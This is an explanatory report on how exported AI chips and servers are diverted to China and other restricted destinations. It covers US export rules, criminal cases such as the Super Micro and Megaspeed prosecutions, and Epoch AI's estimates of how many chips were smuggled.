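# Diversion and leakage of exported AI chips and models

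## What is exported, what is controlled and what the seller can see

In export control, diversion is the movement of an exported item to a place or user other than the one the seller declared or the seller's government licensed. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also face model leakage, in which a trained model or its abilities reach someone the developer did not approve. Most of the public evidence on both comes from the United States, which aims its controls on AI exports mainly at China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, is in charge of these controls.

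When BIS announced its first broad rule on AI chips in October 2022, it argued that advanced chips help China's armed forces build weapons (including weapons of mass destruction), plan and decide faster, and run autonomous systems. It also cited human rights abuses. AI chips are general-purpose, so the same processors that recommend videos can train a model to find targets in satellite photographs. A government can therefore infer little from a buyer's civilian business about how the chips will be used a year later.

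### Chips, servers and weights

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic behind AI models, mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Nvidia's H100 and B200 are examples. Buyers seldom handle loose chips. A server builder mounts the accelerators, commonly eight at a time, in a chassis with ordinary processors, memory and network ports. A data centre operator then stacks the servers in racks, powers and cools them, and wires them together so that thousands of chips can work on one model.

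Training a model produces its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without asking the developer. The weights are stored as data that is easy to carry. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, and a pocket-sized portable drive can hold several times that. Copying the weights leaves the original file in place, so nothing is missing afterward, as it would be if someone stole a server.

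BIS ranks chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher just because it uses shorter, less precise numbers. The H100 performs half as many operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. The main chip control of October 2023 begins at a TPP of 4,800. TPP can also be added across chips, so BIS can set a limit for a whole data centre, as it did in November 2026.

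### The chain from designer to data centre

An accelerator can reach its user by several routes, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) traces the main ones. Some customers buy directly from a chip designer such as Nvidia, and some buy from a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo. Others buy from a reseller, which buys from a distributor. Arrow Electronics, Ingram Micro and TD Synnex are among the handful of big distributors, which rarely sell to end customers. The resellers are numerous, mostly small, and spread around the world.

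Each firm in the chain deals with the next one along, and by default that is about as far as it can see.

| Firm | What it ordinarily sees | Where its sight ends |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | The server builder, distributor or large customer that places the order; the quantity and delivery address | The buyers of the finished servers, unless a partner reports them |
| Server builder | The configuration, the serial numbers, the payer and the delivery address | Any sale that a distributor or reseller makes afterwards |
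| Distributor | The reseller and its orders | The reseller's customer, beyond whatever name the reseller supplies |
| Reseller | The customer's stated identity, address and purpose | The racks, once delivery is over |
| Data centre | The hardware, its power draw and the tenants who pay for it | The owners behind a tenant, and much of what the tenant computes |

Contracts and repair work can both give any of these sellers more information. A firm that installs and services the machines learns more about where they are than one that only ships and bills for them. But small resellers, which are the most numerous, see the least.

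Before a shipment leaves, the exporter must file its details electronically, and BIS, the Census Bureau and customs officers can all read the filing. Avellar and Grunewald point out that these records show cumulative shipments, not what a building holds today. The ordinary record-keeping rules do not require a buyer to keep inventory logs, but data centres with a special BIS authorisation, called Data Center Validated End User status, must keep them and report twice a year. The two researchers also do not think anyone could track every chip through paperwork, because the trail runs through too many countries, foreign companies hold the records, and people forge documents.

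### What counts as an export

US controls on AI chips are part of the Export Administration Regulations. Whether a sale needs a licence generally depends on the item, the country of destination, the end user and the end use, according to *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

In *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) distinguishes three events. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States in any manner. A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within the same foreign country, so it can happen without the goods moving. A stopover does not change the destination, so BIS treats goods that pass through Singapore on their way to China as an export to China.

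US-origin goods remain subject to the regulations wherever they are and however many owners they have had. BIS also claims authority over certain products made abroad with US technology, which matters because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's accelerators. BIS may require a licence for the sale of any item subject to the regulations, but not every such sale needs one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines the end user as the person abroad who receives an item and ultimately uses it. The definition expressly excludes forwarding agents and intermediaries. A freight company that takes delivery in order to pass the goods along is an "intermediate consignee", and a reseller that does the same is not an end user, even if the order form lists it as one. The end use is what the item is for.

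Country Group D:5 is the US list of countries under a US arms embargo. China is on it, and US export rules count Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). BIS usually names Macau alongside the group. The Entity List names particular foreign companies, institutes and people, and a seller needs a specific licence to supply them.

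According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, another law firm's note, BIS has since November 2023 required a licence to send advanced computing items, including AI chips, to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau. The rule applies wherever the company itself is located, so a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese firm counts as a Chinese buyer for this purpose. BIS repeated this in guidance of 31 May 2026, after it had stopped enforcing a later rule and some exporters might have thought the older requirement had lapsed too.

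### What a seller has to know

Many of these duties depend on what the seller knew. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines knowledge to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is so or will be so. BIS infers that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or willfully avoids learning the facts.

*BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags*, from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets out how sellers should check a deal. A seller first looks for red flags, meaning anything abnormal in the deal that suggests a wrong destination, user or purpose. If it finds none, and no specific rule requires more, it may rely on what the customer says and repeat it in the export documents. If it finds one, it has to ask about it, and can go ahead if the explanation is good. If it ships without a good explanation, it risks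 BIS treating it as having known about the problem. BIS advises sellers in that position to drop the deal or put all the facts before the agency, for instance in a licence application.

BIS gives more than two dozen examples of red flags. They include a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, a customer offering cash for a very expensive item that buyers normally finance, a customer declining routine installation or maintenance, and a final destination that is a freight forwarder. Others are more relevant to the AI trade, such as a new customer whose managers or lead engineers overlap with those of a company on the Entity List. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS published further indicators for AI chips in May 2025, among them a data centre without the power, cooling or floor space for the hardware it claims to run. This indicator is useful because electricity supply is hard to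 fake, so a seller can check it without trusting the customer.

A seller cannot avoid liability by deliberately staying ignorant, which BIS calls self-blinding. BIS gives the example of a firm that instructs its sales staff to tell customers not to discuss the real end use. Such a policy usually makes the penalty worse. BIS can also attribute one employee's knowledge to the whole firm, so a salesman's damaging email may count against the firm even if no manager opened it.

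The rules still leave a gap, because a firm's duty to ask is triggered by information that reaches it, and very little gets through three layers of resellers. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they have knowledge that the reseller intends to divert the products. A firm that orders its staff not to ask has broken the rules, but one that sells through distributors and hears nothing probably has not.

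The foreign reseller is itself liable, on the principle that "the law follows the goods", but enforcing the law against it is difficult. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose a civil penalty on its own, but a criminal case requires an indictment and then an extradition, and investigators may need another government's help even to see the company's books. BIS has narrowed this enforcement gap through its guidance for sellers, which now treats uncertainty about the ultimate owner or user as a red flag in itself and singles out advanced computing items as goods for which a seller would typically have that information.

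### The rules since October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has rewritten these controls about once a year, and more often lately. It issued the first broad controls on advanced chips and supercomputers in October 2022, followed by *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) in October 2023 and *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) in December 2024. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, added a control on model weights in January 2025, but BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule on affiliates of listed companies, which a notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)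 changed the treatment of certain chips bound for China in January 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It restricted remote use of chips, extended licensing to five more countries, including Malaysia, and formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

### Four questions about one sale

Suppose a US server builder sells 50 servers, each with eight H100s, to a Malaysian-owned data-centre company outside Kuala Lumpur. The buyer declares that it will use them to detect fraud for local banks, and BIS grants a licence. A year later, an official who wants to find out whether anything has gone wrong has four separate questions to ask.

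1. Did the chip move? The company may have crated up the servers and flown them to Shenzhen. That is an unlicensed re-export, the plainest form of diversion, and it leaves traces: air waybills, payments, a half-empty hall in Malaysia.
2. Did the user change? The servers may still be bolted to the same floor while a Chinese AI company rents them over the internet to train its own model. Nothing has passed through customs. (If the company had instead sold the machines to a neighbour, the user would also have changed, by an in-country transfer.)
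3. Did the use change? The Malaysian company may have kept the machines and taken on a contract to analyse drone footage for an army. Place and holder are as declared. But an in-country transfer includes a change of end use, so this too can break the rules.
4. Did the model's abilities leave? A US developer may have installed its model on the servers to serve the banks. An intruder copies the weights, or a customer sends the model millions of questions and trains a rival on the answers, a method called distillation. Every chip is where the licence put it, doing what the buyer declared.

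An inspector who came only to count servers would catch the first of these. The count would come out right in the other three.

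## Chips that leave their declared destination

Most of what the public knows about physical diversion, such as servers flown from Malaysia to Shenzhen, comes from American criminal cases. These cases are unusually detailed, down to text messages and camera footage. But they cover only the schemes that investigators caught, and the claims in them are allegations until a guilty plea or a verdict.

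### Diversion, resale and rental

Reselling exported chips is lawful if the new holder has a licence or doesn't need one. Distributors resell as their business, and data centres usually sell their old machines when they upgrade. Resale becomes diversion when the chips go to someone who needed a licence and had none. It is also diversion when a company orders chips in its own name for a customer the seller could not lawfully supply. In that case, the deception begins with the order form, before anything ships.

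Whether a chip entered China legally also depends on when it was shipped. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market and sold them there until BIS restricted them in late 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. An H800 in a Beijing server room may therefore have arrived legally. The H200 was restricted at first, but President Trump announced in December 2025 that Washington would let Nvidia sell it to China, according to The Wire China. A photograph of a restricted chip in China is therefore weak evidence of diversion without the chip's import date and paperwork.

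Renting out chips gives customers remote access without moving the hardware, so it is not physical diversion. People tend to confuse the two when the suspect is a cloud company, because its normal business is letting outsiders use its hardware. A Chinese customer is evidence of remote access, whereas servers missing from their racks would be evidence of diversion.

### How a scheme works: Operation Gatekeeper

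The US Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, the simplest of the large cases, on 8 December 2025, the same day as the H200 decision. According to The Wire China, the argument over the H200 overshadowed it. Part of the case had already ended that October, when the Houston company Hao Global and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty. The department says they exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. The government seized over $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash.

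Prosecutors charged two other businessmen with conspiracy, and the allegations against them were unproven when announced. The network allegedly bought chips through straw purchasers, who told sellers that the customers were in the United States or somewhere such as Taiwan or Thailand. Workers in American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with ones naming "SANDKYAN", a company that did not exist. The shipping papers described the contents as generic computer parts.

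Court papers in this case and others describe much the same sequence, though few schemes use every step.

1. A front buyer places the order. It has to look like a plausible user of accelerators in a country that may receive them.
2. Paperwork backs it up. A statement names the front as the end user, and a lease or an invoice may lend support.
3. The goods pass through a third country. In a separate case from March 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes three people who allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company, to ship to China through Thailand.
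4. Someone changes what the goods look like, with new labels, plain boxes or a dull customs description. This can happen before the goods leave the United States, as in Gatekeeper, or at the stopover.
5. Brokers with customers in China arrange the rest: how many servers to order, where to deliver them and how the money travels.

None of this takes much technical skill, since each document only has to satisfy the next firm in the chain.

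### The Super Micro case

The Super Micro case allegedly followed the same sequence on a far larger scale, except that two of the people accused of coaching the front buyer worked for the seller.

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, director and senior vice president of an American server builder. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors called a "fixer". The indictment does not name the company, but Super Micro has acknowledged that the case concerns two of its employees and a contractor, according to NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

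The U.S. Department of Justice's press release on the indictment, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, alleges that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. According to the release, the manufacturer assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. False records naming Company-1 as the end user went first to the manufacturer's own staff, who had to approve the allocation of servers before any could ship. The servers held B200, H100 and H200 chips, and nobody involved had a licence to send them to China.

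Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and news reports often give that total as the amount diverted. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of the servers assembled in the United States went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They may well believe that most of the $2.5 billion worth went there, but they tie only the $510 million to a specific period and destination. The number of machines is less clear. In the same release, an FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers", while prosecutors described thousands of dummy servers used in place of real ones.

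NonPro Archive, citing the indictment, reports that Super Micro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and started audits as Company-1's orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly tried to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of working with Company-1's executives to manage the auditors' access, arranging for a "friendly" auditor, and helping to produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases. Such leases would have addressed BIS's red flag about missing floor space, but a check of the power connection might have been harder to pass.

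The dummies were non-working replicas of the company's servers. Prosecutors say the defendants set them out in Company-1's rented warehouses for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025, after the real machines had gone to China. Some of the same replicas were used again for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025. Before that visit, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and move them onto the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras in the warehouse recorded them doing this. An inspector who compared the serial numbers on the stickers with the shipping list would presumably have found a match, which is a serious problem for any check that relies on looking at the outside of a machine.

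Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive wrote to stakeholders that the men had deceived the company and that their alleged conduct broke its policies. The company cut ties with all three, Liaw resigned from the board, and the independent directors opened an investigation with help from a law firm and a consultancy.

#### Pleas and trial

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026, according to the court docket (Freifeld, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Three of the four counts were conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026), and the fourth was obstruction of justice (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). The plea binds only Sun, but one participant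 has now admitted to a conspiracy that prosecutors had previously only alleged.

Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is a fugitive. Patel, writing for the small outlet Startup Fortune, reports that the court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defence. The March date may no longer hold, because it predates a new indictment with a new defendant. The export conspiracy count carries up to 20 years in prison, and the other two original counts up to five years each.

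#### The December 2026 indictment

The March indictment contained little about who in China wanted the servers or who paid for them. On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the original and offers an answer to both questions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against Shuwei "Sam" Shao alongside Liaw and Chang, and alleged that the diversion was partly on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and its customers.

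Shao is the chief executive and owner of a Chinese electronics company that prosecutors say has links to both Megaspeed and the Chinese military, according to AP's *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026). Prosecutors allege that he financed the purchase of servers, coordinated their shipment to China, and used his companies as a front to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and Chinese customers. AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that, according to the Justice Department, one of those companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. Shao is not in US custody and is probably in China. AP could not establish whether he had a lawyer who could comment.

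The new allegations include that Liaw pushed Super Micro's compliance staff to "speed up their compliance review" when they raised concerns about suspicious purchases. According to AP, he texted Shao in July 2025 that the company was starting to take orders for Nvidia servers and asked, "Boss, can you quickly order 256 servers?" Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its no-sale list the month before.

Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that Super Micro placed a compliance hold on Megaspeed around late February 2025. Sun allegedly told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass Super Micro's checks, and Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company. If this is right, the check stopped Megaspeed from ordering under its own name, but the order came back under another company's name. The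 outlet produced this digest with AI tools, so these details need checking against the indictment.

### Megaspeed

The indictment appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling, according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026). Suspicion of the company is much older. Alice Huang founded it in 2023, and it won Nvidia's approval within four days, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). The company grew out of the Singapore arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming business, and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. The indictment does not name Huang or accuse her of wrongdoing.

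US officials first became worried about Megaspeed because of a mismatch in the numbers. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) reports that the company has acquired more than 136,000 GPUs since 2023, for between $4.6 billion and $4.8 billion. The count and the spending are roughly consistent, since they imply about $34,000 per GPU, a believable price for an accelerator with its share of a server. The catalogued total is about 86,000, some 50,000 fewer. Separately, Tom's Hardware reported that officials had noticed Megaspeed importing more hardware than its disclosed data centres could house.

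A gap like this justifies an inspection but does not prove diversion. Hardware may sit in a warehouse for months until a building's power is connected. Megaspeed may have used undisclosed sites or resold machines lawfully. Customs data can also count a server twice if it goes abroad for repair and comes back. But each of these explanations would leave evidence that an inspector could find, such as a full warehouse or a bill of sale, and there should be a lot of it with 50,000 GPUs missing from the catalogue.

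The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. US authorities asked for Nvidia's sales records on the company in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June. Megaspeed still imported $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after the ban, by Bloomberg's count (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Nvidia's ban covers only its own sales, so cutting off Megaspeed would also require bans by the server builders and resellers that already have the chips or buy them from someone else.

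Company records that Reuters reviewed suggest that much more was planned. They cover $13.3 billion in Nvidia hardware deals, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*. These include $3.6 billion of deposits involving a unit of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, and an $804 million order for Nvidia's GB300 systems from a supplier with links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker. The $13.3 billion total measures recorded deals rather than deliveries, so it can't be compared directly with the import figures.

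Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder. According to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026), Bloomberg traced one GB300 rack there to the Taiwanese server builder Gigabyte, and a company called Shuoyao had pledged the rack as security for a $14 million loan. Shuoyao says its ties to Megaspeed are "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". The rack is fairly strong evidence that restricted hardware reached Shanghai, but much weaker evidence about who sent it.

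Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it runs a "legitimate and lawful business". In November 2026 it said it had cooperated with US inspections and hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and verify its compliance practices, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census is the right response to a gap in the numbers if it includes switching the machines on.

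Nvidia's answer has shifted somewhat. In 2025 it said that it had found no evidence of diversion. In early December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers that it still had no evidence against Megaspeed, but he promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter. Oreskovic reports that he also testified that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably came from its "customer's customer's customer". Nvidia knew Megaspeed well as a big customer, though the phrase is a fair description of the sales chain. According to *Fortune*, Huang also said that Nvidia had blacklisted Megaspeed for refusing to open some boxes. If so, the lack of evidence carries limited weight, since Nvidia's inspectors could not say what the closed boxes contained.

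Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or its chief executive of taking part in the scheme. Days before the new indictment, the Attorney General said there was no evidence that the chief executive had broken the law. Nvidia says it is cooperating with law enforcement, according to *Suspects conspired to divert Nvidia products to China, US Justice Department claims* (Combs, 2026).

### What open records show

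C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks through public data, tried to find diverted chips without the subpoenas and seized phones that criminal cases depend on. Its September 2026 study used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate registries (C4ADS, 2026).

The Chinese records showed that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of larger equipment contracts worth millions of dollars and came through companies without credentials for the trade. Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. In the trade data, C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.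 It also found that Megaspeed has a network of owners who "may have ties" to China.

The 50 shipments were small, worth an average of $268,000 each, roughly the price of a single server with eight H100s. If the Super Micro allegations are true, one scheme moved about 38 times their combined value in three weeks.

C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume, and its method makes that very likely. The study counted only chips that a document named explicitly, so it would miss a shipment whose papers said "computer parts", like those in Gatekeeper. The government records also covered only about six months. Some buyers are also less likely to leave records, because a public university may have to publish a contract award, while a private Chinese AI company can buy a thousand servers without telling anyone. So the study probably detects small and careless buyers best,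 and they may differ a good deal from the buyers who matter most.

The study may also overcount. A contract award shows that an institute agreed to buy a chip, not that it received one, and some restricted chip models entered China lawfully before the rules changed and may now be circulating second-hand. C4ADS writes that the chips "likely" reach Chinese users by the routes it describes, which seems about right. The study is good evidence that these routes exist and that buyers with defence ties use them, but it gives only a low minimum estimate of the volume.

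### Dies that reached Huawei

The definition of diversion is harder to apply to items that go astray before they become working chips than to finished machines with serial numbers.

In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a die made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. A die is a rectangle of silicon, cut from a wafer, that a packaging plant mounts, often next to memory, to make a usable chip. US rules had stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with links to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo and informed the Commerce Department. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington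 think tank, later put the number of dies at more than two million.

If Sophgo ordered the dies for Huawei, the case fits the definition of diversion well enough, because the declared user was one company and the real user another. But it had almost none of the usual signs. Sophgo was openly Chinese, so nobody had to disguise the country of destination. There was no data centre to inspect, and a bare die has no server label to check against a shipping list. One could reasonably call the case a fraud on the manufacturer and keep "diversion" for finished goods.

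The broader use of "diversion" seems better, because in both cases a barred company gets the computing power. But the remedy has to be different. A firm that sells servers has to guess what its customer will do with them, while a chip factory works from the customer's own design files. TSMC therefore had a full description of the product before making it, though its staff may not have been able to recognise it as Huawei's. The best time to catch this kind of diversion is before production, because a location check on the finished accelerator years later would find it in a Huawei server in China, where Huawei intended it to be.

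BIS responded in January 2025 by putting Sophgo on the Entity List and issuing what the industry calls the foundry due-diligence rule. (A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs.) Under the rule, BIS presumes that any logic chip made with a process of 16 or 14 nanometres or finer is a controlled data-centre chip, which needs a licence to go to China. The foundry can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved or authorised the chip's designer. It can also overcome it if the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion) and the count is confirmed by an approved packaging company, or by the foundry itself if it packages the chip outside the restricted countries.

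Before the presumption, a foundry could largely accept a customer's claim that a chip was modest and had a modest purpose, unless it saw a red flag. Now an unknown designer's word is not enough, and someone who handles the physical chip has to vouch for its size. Counting transistors at the packaging stage also addresses the trick of ordering several small dies and joining them into one large chip later. The rule's weakness is that it depends on the reliability of the packaging companies on the approved list.

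### Russia and Iran

The best-documented case of AI servers reaching Russia comes from Indian trade records that Bloomberg analysed in October 2024. Shreya Life Sciences, an Indian pharmaceutical company, exported 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers to Russia between April and August 2024, for about $300 million. Most had come to India from Malaysia. Each server is built to hold eight accelerators, but the records don't identify every chip inside, so the exact amount of computing power that reached Russia is uncertain. India has not joined the Western sanctions on Russia, so the exports may have been legal there, even though the US claims that its law applies to American goods through every resale.

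Smaller parts are diverted too. Ukraine's military intelligence reported in 2025 that it had found an Nvidia Jetson Orin module in a Russian V2U attack drone. The Jetson is a small computer for robots and cameras that hobbyists can buy online. It falls far below the performance threshold for data-centre chips, but Russia is under a much broader embargo, so a Jetson that ends up there has still been diverted.

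The public cases involving Iran are mostly about ordinary electronics, and some are old. Super Micro pleaded guilty to a felony in 2006 over computer parts sold to Iran in breach of the US embargo, and paid a $150,000 fine.

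## How many chips have been diverted

Nobody has counted the accelerators smuggled into China, so researchers estimate the number. One method adds up the known cases and divides by the share of smuggling that comes to light. If investigators have found 100 chips and usually find one in four, the total is about 400. The result depends heavily on that share, which nobody can observe. Another method multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells.

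The most detailed attempt, *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) by the research group Epoch AI, uses both methods. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, so a newer B200 counts as about 2.5. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China.

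Epoch AI produced these figures with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain input from a range the researchers consider plausible, works out the total, and repeats this many times. The interval holds the middle 90% of the results. It reflects the researchers' own judgement about the inputs, so it isn't a margin of error like a pollster's.

### The list of cases

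The calculation starts from a list of 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, ranging from a college student with six chips to the Super Micro servers. The list excludes attempts known to have failed. The total is about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents.

Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents, or 89%. For Super Micro, Epoch AI counted all $2.5 billion of servers in the indictment, converted that to about 80,000 chips, and assumed that half were B200s, which gives about 141,000 H100-equivalents. For Megaspeed, it counted the 50,000 GPUs that the company had imported but Nvidia had not catalogued, and assumed that 80% were B200s, which adds another 111,000. The other ten cases add up to about 30,000.

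The evidence behind the rows varies a lot. The row for Hao Global, the Houston company in Operation Gatekeeper, is based on a plea deal, but it covers only 1,776 chips, about 1% of the list's total. The Super Micro row is based on an indictment, and the Megaspeed row is the difference between two numbers in a news story.

Epoch AI discounts the list accordingly. In each run of its simulation, between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers and between zero and 50,000 Megaspeed chips reach China. Epoch AI also discounts the total for false or exaggerated reports in general, keeping a median of 80% of it, with a 90% interval of 61% to 94%.

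At the middle of these ranges, three quarters of the Super Micro row is about 106,000 H100-equivalents, half of the Megaspeed row is about 56,000, and the small cases add 30,000. Taking 80% of the sum gives about 153,000 H100-equivalents that investigators or journalists have found and that arrived.

### The share that comes to light

The next step is to divide by the detection rate, which is the share of all smuggled computing power that has surfaced in an indictment or a news report. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 25%, by analogy with estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and that 33% of corporate fraud comes to light. The group argues that drug smuggling is a worse comparison because a missed drug shipment will probably never be found, whereas investigators who catch a chip broker can read years of old invoices and messages and discover earlier shipments.

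There are reasons to assume a lower detection rate. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes BIS as under-resourced and notes that past smuggling of US technology to China rarely led to penalties. Investigations are also slow. Epoch AI notes a long gap between BIS's hold on Super Micro's shipments to Company-1 and the indictment, and other cases may be in a similar gap now. However, large schemes need warehouses, financing and many participants, so the biggest may be the most likely to be discovered.

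The main text of Epoch AI's report gives the 90% interval for the detection rate as 10% to 80%, while a footnote gives it as 10% to 60%. This is how the total moves across both ranges if the 153,000 stays fixed:

| Assumed detection rate | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 40% | 380,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

The discrepancy between the text and the footnote affects only the low end of the range, by about 65,000. The detection rate matters more, since it alone can change the estimate eightfold. The full simulation of the diversion side, which varies every input, has a median of about 530,000 and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million, hardly wider than the table's range.

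Dividing by a fixed detection rate also makes the estimate jump whenever a large case is revealed. Without the Super Micro row, the same hand calculation at 25% gives about 275,000. Adding the row brings the total to 610,000, so an indictment that revealed about 85,000 H100-equivalents (after discounts) raises the estimate by about 340,000, even though it didn't change how many chips had been smuggled. If 610,000 is right, the detection rate before the indictment was about 11%, and an estimate that assumed 25% at the time was far too low. The next big case could show that 25% is still too high, but the list alone can't show whether more big cases remain.

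### Counting from the Chinese side

Many smuggled chips reach users in China through dealers who advertise. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors online, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell restricted chips. Epoch AI used this reporting to estimate that there were 38 to 150 vendors in 2024, and gave a wider range of 20 to 200 for 2025, when there was less reporting.

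Estimates of sales per vendor are far more uncertain, ranging from 204 to 12,000 chips a year. For April to July 2025, Epoch AI allowed for a few much larger sellers. US restrictions on the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, had pushed customers towards the grey market, and the *Financial Times* reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips in those months. Finally, the simulation scales up the total to include chips that users import without a dealer. Its median estimate is that dealers handle about 82% of the total.

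Using mid-range values, 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each come to 120,000 chips a year, and dividing by 82% gives about 146,000. The reporting supports that order of magnitude but not a more precise figure, because vendors may exaggerate their stock to attract buyers, several may advertise the same servers, and a chip that one vendor sells to another can be counted twice.

The resale side gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combined the two sides by averaging their random draws, with more weight on diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000, closer to the resale median than to the diversion median of 530,000 despite the heavier weight on diversion. This is because both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and averaging a high draw with an ordinary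 one raises the median.

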